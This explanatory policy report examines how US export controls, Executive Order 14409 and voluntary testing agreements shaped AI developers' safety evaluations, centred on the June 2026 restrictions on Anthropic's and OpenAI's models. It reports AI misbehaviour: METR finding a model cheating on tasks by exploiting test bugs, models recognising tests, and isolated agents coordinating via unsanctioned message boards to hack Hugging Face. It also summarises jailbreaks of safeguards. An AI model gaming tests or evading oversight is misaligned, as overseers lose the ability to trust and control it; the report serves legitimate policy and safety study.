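# How licensing and export-control regimes affect AI developers' safety evaluation practices

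## How model licensing, export controls and safety evaluation work

Safety evaluation is the testing of an AI model's dangerous capabilities, safeguards and behaviour, before or after release. Governments have begun to restrict when developers may release their most capable models and who may use them. Some of these restrictions are licensing regimes, under which a developer needs official permission to release, export or share a model. Others are export controls, which limit the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. All of these restrictions rely on testing, because officials have few other ways to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. But they can also change how testing is done. They can exclude some testers, shift attention towards the dangers that the government measures, change testers' deadlines, and leave a company worse off for finding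 a flaw. The strength of these effects is disputed, as is whether they make testing better or worse overall, and the direct evidence from AI developers is recent and limited.

### What a safety evaluation consists of

Capability tests measure how much a model could help someone who wanted to cause harm. Testers collect tasks from a dangerous field, such as finding an exploitable bug in real software or planning the synthesis of a toxic compound. They give the model tools and repeated attempts, score the results, and compare the score with human experts' scores or with a threshold they set beforehand. Good tasks are hard to write and no developer employs specialists in every field, so outside firms write some of them. In October 2026, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to model developers, published a chemistry-risk benchmark called DualChem in partnership with the US government's testing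 centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to get a model to do what its safeguards should block. Those safeguards include refusals that developers train into the model and separate programs that scan prompts and answers. A technique that gets past them is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful tasks. One working jailbreak proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but a failed campaign shows only that these particular testers found no way to do it in the hours they had. A rule that reduces the number or skill of testers therefore makes a failed campaign weaker evidence that the safeguards work.

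Assessments of conduct test whether a model, without being told to, deceives the people it works for, gets around restrictions or interferes with monitoring while it works on a task. Testers set up situations that tempt it to do these things, then read its actions and written reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in use, so these results are harder to trust than a score on a chemistry exam. Assessments also draw on incidents outside the laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes one from 2026, in which hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents used unsanctioned message boards to coordinate a large-scale hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

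The developer's own staff do all three kinds of work first and have the fullest access, including to the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Developers hire contractors for skills their staff lack, mostly specialists in biology or security and people who are good at jailbreaking. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research focus on how much a model can do unsupervised and on deceptive behaviour, usually under an agreement with the developer about access and publication. Government institutes, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), focus on capabilities relevant to national security and on whether safeguards work.

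Some of these people need a different version of the model from the one customers get. If a model refuses a question about nerve agents, a tester can't tell whether the model could have answered, and someone who later jailbreaks it or steals its weights would not face that refusal. Capability testers therefore want a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so they can see what Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) calls the "unmitigated capabilities". Red-teamers, by contrast, need the safeguards exactly as customers will get them. A version without safeguards is also among the most dangerous things a developer can give an outsider, so if the law made sharing risky, developers would probably become careful with this version early.

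### CAISI and its voluntary agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and tests models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI reached the first agreements in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

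*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) observes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release, but did not provide for publishing the test findings and did not include other frontier developers. CAISI published some reports but then stopped, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why.

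By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director had been hired and fired within days in April, and the successor resigned after a few months. Two unnamed former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The budget and the vacancy are on the record, but the account of informal reporting rests on those two people, as does some critics' worry that officials might soften findings to please the industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

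### From export to "is informed" letter

Unlike testing by agreement, export control does not leave the decision to release with the developer. It was developed for physical goods with military uses, and its terms fit software awkwardly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. In its basic sense, to export an item is to send it out of the United States, physically or electronically. To re-export it is to send it from one foreign country to another. The item remains under American jurisdiction abroad, so a reseller in Singapore may need an American licence to send American chips to a third country.

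A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer who shows controlled drawings to a colleague on a work visa counts as exporting them. Foreign persons include companies incorporated outside the United States but not US citizens or permanent residents.

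None of these acts is illegal in itself. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the item's classification number under the regulations, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. A company that needs one applies to BIS and waits. If it goes ahead without a licence, it risks civil and criminal penalties. BIS normally sets out licence requirements in published rules.

BIS can use a confidential "is informed" letter to require one company to get a licence for a named item, without issuing a general rule. HSF Kramer, a law firm, notes that BIS sent such letters to Nvidia in 2025 about products bound for China. On 12 June 2026, Commerce used one to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to HSF Kramer, this was the first time that export controls had restricted foreign access to frontier models,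 the most capable models of their day.

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

People use Anthropic's Fable by sending prompts to a server and getting answers back, without receiving the model's weights, architecture or source code. Whether this counts as an export is unsettled, and *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that it does not.

The argument depends on the meaning of "release", since a deemed export requires a release of technology. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A hosted model resembles cloud computing, and its users see even less of the technology than someone who briefly sees an item.

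Commerce would most likely respond by pointing to distillation, in which a group of users puts a very large number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Access then gradually becomes close to possession. The essay replies by comparing this to reconstructing human-readable source code from object code, the version that a computer runs. Engineers can do this, though slowly and inefficiently, yet the regulations exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. The essay concludes that if the possibility of laborious extraction does not make object code a release, it should not make access to a model a release either.

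The analogy is good, but it supports less than the essay claims. BIS's exclusion of object code was a drafting choice, and it does not settle how other cases will be treated. Distillation is also a practical concern, since Anthropic has frequently warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from its models by systematically querying them. A court concerned with how much technology leaves the country in practice could take those warnings into account.

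The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another possibility, that a single answer counts as controlled technology when it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. This would settle the argument over release, because an answer plainly reaches the user. But the theory fits the June letter badly, because the letter named the two models and Commerce did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. The letter's legal citations also raise doubts. Commerce relied partly on a section about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreign nationals in general without explaining which of those uses the models served. It also cited a broader statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, but that power does not settle whether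 hosted access is an export.

Putting models on the control list would have been simpler. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a classification for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May, before Commerce had occasion to apply it to a model like Fable. The classification would have covered only weights, so the question of how to treat hosted answers would have remained. Sanctions law goes further in one respect, because the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services. However, the statute behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", and the Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

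Anthropic did not contest the June order in court, and Commerce lifted it on 30 June. Legion, a legal-technology company whose Canadian teams lost access, had sued a week earlier, arguing among other things that the models are informational materials. The controls affect safety testers unevenly. According to both the essay and Rozenshtein, access to weights is probably a release, so once a licence requirement exists, a regulator could easily apply it to a foreign employee who works on the weights in San Francisco. Whether it would also cover an outside tester in London who queries the model over the internet is contested. A cautious company that has just received a letter may block both kinds of access before finding out whether the law requires it.

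### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, ten days before that letter, President Trump signed an order that set out a voluntary approach to the most capable models before their release. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), covers model testing.

Under it, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, and the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A participating developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release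 it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the stated aim of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On the day it was signed, the White House said in a social media post quoted by PBS that it was not overseeing all new models and that doing so would chill free speech and innovation.

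The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, and the order sets no date for release to anyone else. Summaries often get this period wrong. HSF Kramer, for example, describes a review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the trusted partners' early access could therefore last indefinitely, and a model might never reach the public. This is a reading of what the text permits, not evidence that anyone intends it. The same article reports that officials originally planned on 90 days and reduced the period to 30 to placate the industry.

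The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, or that deceives its operators, does not become a covered frontier model for that reason. The Congressional Research Service sees this as a continuing shift from AI safety, in the sense of encoding human values in models, towards protecting AI and infrastructure from attack. The order does not name CAISI, which has completed more than 40 evaluations. It gives CAISI's parent institute a consulting role and leaves the decision on a model to the NSA.

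That concentration is the main complaint in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Mingyan Liu. The NSA helps to set the standard and then judges which models meet it, and no outside experts can catch its errors. An error could delay a harmless model by weeks or let a dangerous one pass. Developers cannot see what the tests contain or check that officials apply them evenly across companies, so the Federation of American Scientists warns that they may decide taking part is not worth the trouble. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the order on the whole but was also uneasy about how vaguely it describes the choice of models. The Congressional Research Service adds that companies that join may face more probing questions about their training data, their model's architecture and their own red-teaming results.

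### The unpublished framework

Many of the details that would answer these complaints belong in the framework the order called for, which the government has not published. The agencies finished it on time, at the start of August 2026. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret, but not the framework. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said the White House planned no public release and would give details only to participating companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" in a post that Fortune (2026) reported. More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still not public.

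Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for the organisation, said that the framework's contents, the companies involved and the legal basis remained undisclosed. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still secret as of early November 2026.

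The refusal came with an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an account on a small news site, reports that the index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, which the government is withholding partly on national security grounds. Another is a May draft of the executive order, the only record the government offers on legal authority.

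The other 28 are emails, and one Commerce letter, that tell AI laboratories which trusted partners officials have cleared for early access to a covered model. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners by name about five weeks before the framework was final. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to it. This suggests, but does not prove, that early users come from a developer's existing customers, which would leave little room for independent evaluators who are not customers.

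Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters more directly to testers, because UK AISI is part of the British government. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, and the British government did not answer its questions.

### Four instruments

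Public debate runs several different restrictions together under the word "licensing". They act at different moments and put different demands on a developer.

| Instrument | When it applies | What it demands of the developer | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Before release | Obtain permission, or do not release | No general federal requirement for AI models; a subject of proposals in Congress |
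| Voluntary pre-release review | Before release to trusted partners | Nothing by law; participants give access for up to 30 days | Executive Order 14409 |
| Order against a released model | After release | Restrict or withdraw the model until the government relents | The letter to Anthropic of June 2026 |
| Nationality limits on access | At any stage, including internal testing | Establish who is a foreign national, then exclude them or obtain a licence | The same letter |

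Test results serve a different purpose in each regime. Under prior approval, a developer needs them to release its model, so it has a strong incentive to produce the results the regulator wants. In a voluntary review, they inform a discussion that either side can leave. An order against a released model can be issued without systematic testing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an opinion piece, criticized the June order for following no formal testing process or agreed threshold. A nationality limit depends on citizenship and residence, not on how a person would use the model, so it applies to foreign red-teamers as well as foreign customers.

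Prior approval would also need a statute, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a president who tried to impose it without one. An "is informed" letter relies on existing export law, although it is doubtful that the law fits. Because the government can already use such letters, some critics regard the voluntary review as voluntary in name only. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and Conner both call this de facto licensing, meaning that no law requires permission but developers wait for it because the government can penalise them. HSF Kramer, which is advising companies rather than campaigning, similarly concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the review. The government's power to penalise developers is documented, since Commerce used it ten days after the order. The claim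 that developers now hold models back because of that power is about their motives, and it needs evidence from what they did.

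## The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the government asked it to withhold the model from most customers. Both companies published long accounts of their testing at the time, so outsiders can compare what the developers did before and after the government stepped in. Much of the government's account comes from unnamed officials.

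### How Anthropic tested Fable 5 before launch

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards. Mythos 5 has its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 went to the general public with those safeguards in place. An automatic probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, a separate AI model that helps decide whether to block the request. Blocked requests usually go to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), puts the share of sessions affected at under 5%.

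With its safeguards switched off, the model wrote working attack code against the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the launch.

To test the safeguards, Anthropic wrote a set of hacking tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building ransomware. Older Claude models could complete the tasks most of the time, so a red-teamer's failure was probably due to the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill. An automated red-teaming agent, which could rewind the conversation whenever it was blocked, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. Anthropic also ran a public bounty with Gray Swan, an AI security company. Participants made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly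 1,000 hours of work. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak.

The bounty is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards rather than Fable 5 itself, and they could neither run highly automated attacks nor rewind the conversation after a block. A private bounty did use Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. However, Anthropic acknowledges that its vetting of participants and the bounty's short duration limited the number of attempts. Several outside firms also worked mostly on the Opus variant. One of them, Trajectory Labs, got it to exploit a Firefox vulnerability after spending five days adapting an attack the firm had developed on an earlier version of the safeguards.

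UK AISI tested the launch version and got further. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of malicious work, but not reliably complete a long task. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model. Another partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests to the same version, and none worked. UK AISI most likely succeeded where this partner failed because it developed an attack specifically for this model.

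Anthropic therefore launched knowing that a skilled team had made partial progress towards a universal jailbreak in a few days, and it said so in the announcement. It argued that probably no developer can rule out universal jailbreaks, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch. On the same day, Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, wrote on X of "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

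Three days later, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable's safeguards. The system card's account of that red-teaming names no American agency, so the claim that the US government took part rests on the statement.

### The Amazon report and the order of 12 June

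After the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that this jailbreak prompted the restrictions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is consistent with that report, since it places the order after the government learned of Amazon's finding.

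Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

Government officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June. A person familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that it had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then had several calls with senior officials and argued that the bypass was narrow. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign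 employees. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, and Anthropic said that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that officials had not published the order. Accounts of the order's purpose therefore differ.

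Anthropic says it repeated the work in the Amazon report with other models, and that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the capabilities that set Mythos apart, and that the requests it let through were in what the company calls the safety margin, meaning probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution.

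This is good evidence that the material Amazon extracted was not especially dangerous, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have extracted. If the vulnerabilities were easy enough for Haiku to exploit, the demonstration could not have shown whether the same prompts would also get Fable to help with a hard one. The reports conflict on this point. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. The prompts and transcripts would help settle the matter, but Anthropic's posts do not include them.

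The administration's account mostly concerns Anthropic's conduct. A senior official, whom Fox Business did not name, blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said it had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic beforehand that this release would be the first test case for the new executive order. The official also said the company had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this, saying that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The source also said the first call contained no details, only a demand to take the model down.

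There may have been other motives. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company, which prohibits use of its products in China.

If the official is right, a developer in Anthropic's position could avoid such an order by engaging quickly with the people who report a flaw. Anthropic's account implies that one narrow jailbreak was enough to remove a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases, because every safeguard in use has some narrow jailbreak. The company did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted them to do so under a statute, through a transparent process and on technical grounds.

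### What changed before Fable 5 returned

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a fragile truce. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. The word "approve" accurately describes lifting an export restriction, but it is harder to reconcile with an executive order that disclaims any preclearance of new models.

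The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained in close cooperation with the government to catch the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure resistance to other attacks. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier launch.

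CAISI tested the safeguards before and after this change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", but it doesn't quote the researchers directly, and "they" could mean the new safeguards or both the old and new ones. If it means both, the government's testers thought highly of the old safeguards, whose failure had apparently led to the ban.

Anthropic announced several other measures alongside the classifier. Some of them extend work that it was doing before the order.

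| Area | Before the order | Announced on 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch | Technical staff will work alongside government evaluators during test periods |
| Government testing | Nearly two years of joint work on pre-release tests | Expanded early access to models and their safeguards, and a "significant" allocation of computing power for government testing and research |
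| Jailbreak reports from outsiders | Public and private bounties with Gray Swan | A programme on the HackerOne platform for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and a team to monitor reports around the clock |

Anthropic had doubled the staff by the time it launched Fable, moving people from other teams, so the increase was not a response to the order. It can look like one because the company first gave the figure in the post that announced Fable's return.

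The commitments on government testing are harder to date, because Anthropic describes them as a mixture of existing collaboration and new proposals without marking which is which. Anthropic promised designated government partners early access only to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security. The partners will be able to run their own capability tests on those models and attack the safeguards before broad release. Anthropic also promised to notify officials when it finds significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and to hand over each new safeguard for independent testing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

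These commitments are all voluntary, and Anthropic made them just after losing its best product for nearly three weeks. If Anthropic keeps them, government evaluators would be able to do more testing. The computing power may matter most to CAISI because the centre has a small budget, but Anthropic did not say how much it would provide.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government approached OpenAI before the company launched GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month, including at meetings between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the White House in early June. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, from one unnamed source, that the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked the company to restrict the model at first to a small group of government-approved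 partners. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

The next day, OpenAI opened a limited preview and confirmed that it did so at the government's request. The preview covered the whole model family, including Sol, the most capable model. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies had access.

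Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing the participants. Axios wrote that the government had approved them, and Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that customers needed government clearance first. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), used milder wording, stating that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Requiring clearance gives officials a veto over who uses the model, which sharing a list does not.

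OpenAI had done most of its reported safeguard testing by then. Its automated searches for universal jailbreaks had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip. Outside specialists had red-teamed the models by hand and would continue during the preview. On the day the preview opened, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) already described this testing as more intensive than for any earlier release. The company also planned to use the preview to learn whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. About 20 selected companies can supply some of that information, but they are a narrow sample of those who would use the model after a general release.

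Independent testers had access too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested Sol before deployment on a simulated attack on a corporate network, which Sol completed in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Mythos 5 had completed the same exercise in 6 of 10. The difference between Sol and Mythos means little with so few attempts, but the results suggest that the two models the government was dealing with had broadly similar ability in this kind of attack.

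Testing also extended well beyond cybersecurity. METR found that Sol cheated on software tasks unusually often, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. METR therefore did not consider its estimate of how long a task the model could complete to be robust. UK AISI tested whether the model would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed cases in its unprompted tests, but cautioned that the model sometimes recognised it was being tested.

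CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The government had supported a wider launch as long as these tests raised no concerns. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, again citing one unnamed source, that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead. OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

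A White House official rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies decide the timing and scope of a release and that any testing or meetings with government experts are voluntary. This is correct as a statement of law under Executive Order 14409, but it leaves out the request that OpenAI gave as the reason for its limited launch in late June.

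OpenAI cooperated but objected to the arrangement. It said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the "long-term default", because the process keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI said it accepted the temporary step because this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. Altman told employees much the same, according to Quartz (2026), which also noted that a government-curated list of users went further than the voluntary review in the executive order.

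### What the two cases can show about cause

The best-supported causal link is between the order and Anthropic's new classifier. The company worked with the government to build it against the exact technique in the Amazon report while its models were off the market. It did so even though it considered the behaviour harmless and knew that programmers would face more false alarms. Without the order, it would have had little reason to accept those false alarms so quickly. It might still have blocked the technique eventually, since developers routinely patch reported jailbreaks.

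Whether the new classifier made anyone safer depends on what Amazon found, which is disputed. If Fox Business described the workaround correctly, Anthropic closed a serious hole. If Anthropic's account is right, the company made its model somewhat less useful to programmers to block help that weaker models give freely. Anthropic's account is supported by more published detail, but all of it comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake.

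The cause of the order is less certain. UK AISI's jailbreak was public on 9 June, and its testers said it sometimes got the model through several steps of malicious work. That sounds at least as serious as Amazon's finding, as Anthropic described it. Yet the order came only after Amazon's finding reached the government. The senior official's claim that Anthropic's response was decisive would explain this, and so would the simpler possibility that top officials had heard only about Amazon's jailbreak. At the time, SiliconANGLE could not establish whether UK AISI's work had played any part.

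Anthropic's commitments to government testers are weaker evidence of an effect. When the letter arrived, the company had already been working with officials for about seven weeks on the approach behind the executive order, so it would probably have given them some of the promised access anyway. The order may have expanded the promises or brought them forward, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell by how much.

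For OpenAI, the government's request clearly led to a narrower launch, during which CAISI did additional testing. There is less evidence that the request changed the company's own testing or safeguards. The system cards of 26 June and 9 July both report over 700,000 hours of automated red-teaming. The later card adds a passage to its introduction about a more conservative approach, under which Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, but the passage does not compare them with the preview version's safeguards. OpenAI attributes the caution to its practice of starting with strict safeguards and loosening them later. Officials may have encouraged this caution, but the card does not attribute it to them.

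OpenAI's reasons for agreeing are relevant to the charge of de facto licensing. OpenAI said it agreed because this was the best route to a general release, which implies that it expected refusal to make that release slower or less certain. The request came 13 days after Commerce forced Anthropic's models off the market, so it's reasonable to infer that OpenAI had that example in mind. But OpenAI did not mention that order in its announcement, and its talks with the government about GPT-5.6 began before the order was issued.

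Both companies were also increasing their safety work before the government acted, as their models became better at hacking. Anthropic had doubled its safeguards staff, and OpenAI had already run its most intensive safeguard testing. A simple comparison of their practices in spring and summer would therefore overstate the restrictions' effect. Anthropic complied with its order the same day and OpenAI accepted the limited launch, so neither case shows directly what would have happened to a developer that refused.

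## Three views of what release restrictions do to testing

After the June 2026 restrictions, observers held three views of how release restrictions affect testing. Scholars of approval regulation, along with some officials, expect developers to test more thoroughly if they need evidence that a model is safe before they can release it. Many security researchers expect less thorough testing, because restrictions shut out people who find flaws and give companies reason to fear what those people find. Anthropic and several policy organisations think the effect depends on the form of the rule. They believe a published law that applied equally to every developer would improve testing, whereas secret or improvised orders damage it. Most of these observers were writing mainly about catastrophic risk, cyber defence or presidential power, so their arguments often bear on testing only by implication.

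### The case that restrictions strengthen testing

Under approval regulation, a company may not put a product on the market until it has shown a regulator that the product is safe. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how American law could allow this kind of regulation for AI before a developer trains a model, before it publishes the weights, and before it gives customers access over the internet. Their precedents are aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear licensing, where companies have to produce tests and analysis before they get permission. They argue that an AI version would make developers prepare a safety case before development begins. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a model is safe enough to release.

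Release restrictions are expected to help testing by removing a financial disadvantage. A developer that tests voluntarily pays for the work and may have to delay its product if the results are bad, while a competitor can avoid both. If nobody can sell a model without test results, testing becomes an ordinary cost of business, as clinical trials are for drug companies.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how a government could build up to authorising high-risk models in stages. Developers would first share the results of their own safety tests. Later, independent bodies such as government AI institutes would also run tests, with access to the model and perhaps its weights. Eventually, a regulator could use those independent tests to decide whether to authorise a model. If the results were poor, the regulator could refuse, or it could ask for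 further tests, stronger safeguards or more training on different data. Testers could also examine a model during training. Independent evaluators would gain a lot, since they now depend on whatever access developers agree to give.

Officials also argue that because some dangerous knowledge is secret, a company without security clearances can't reliably judge whether a model's answer about weapons design is correct. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, worked with Anthropic to test whether AI would reveal sensitive nuclear information. Wendin Smith, a senior official there, said the agency's expertise made it "uniquely situated" to support such tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

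In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic also credited governments with deep knowledge of cybersecurity and other national security fields. CyberScoop reported that its collaboration with the two institutes uncovered a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its entire safeguard architecture instead of patching the flaw. This is good evidence that government testers find important flaws, but much weaker evidence for licensing, because both institutes worked by agreement and neither could block a release. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) concludes from CAISI's record that voluntary testing a few weeks before release is enough and that the government needs no new authority.

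Supporters of a power to block releases can reply that a voluntary agreement lasts only as long as the developer finds it convenient. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, came close to saying so at a congressional hearing in July. Asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he said that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that ignore the voluntary route, and that the industry knows this (S&P Global, 2026). On this reasoning, the possibility of receiving an "is informed" letter will make developers keep their testing promises more carefully, even if they never receive one.

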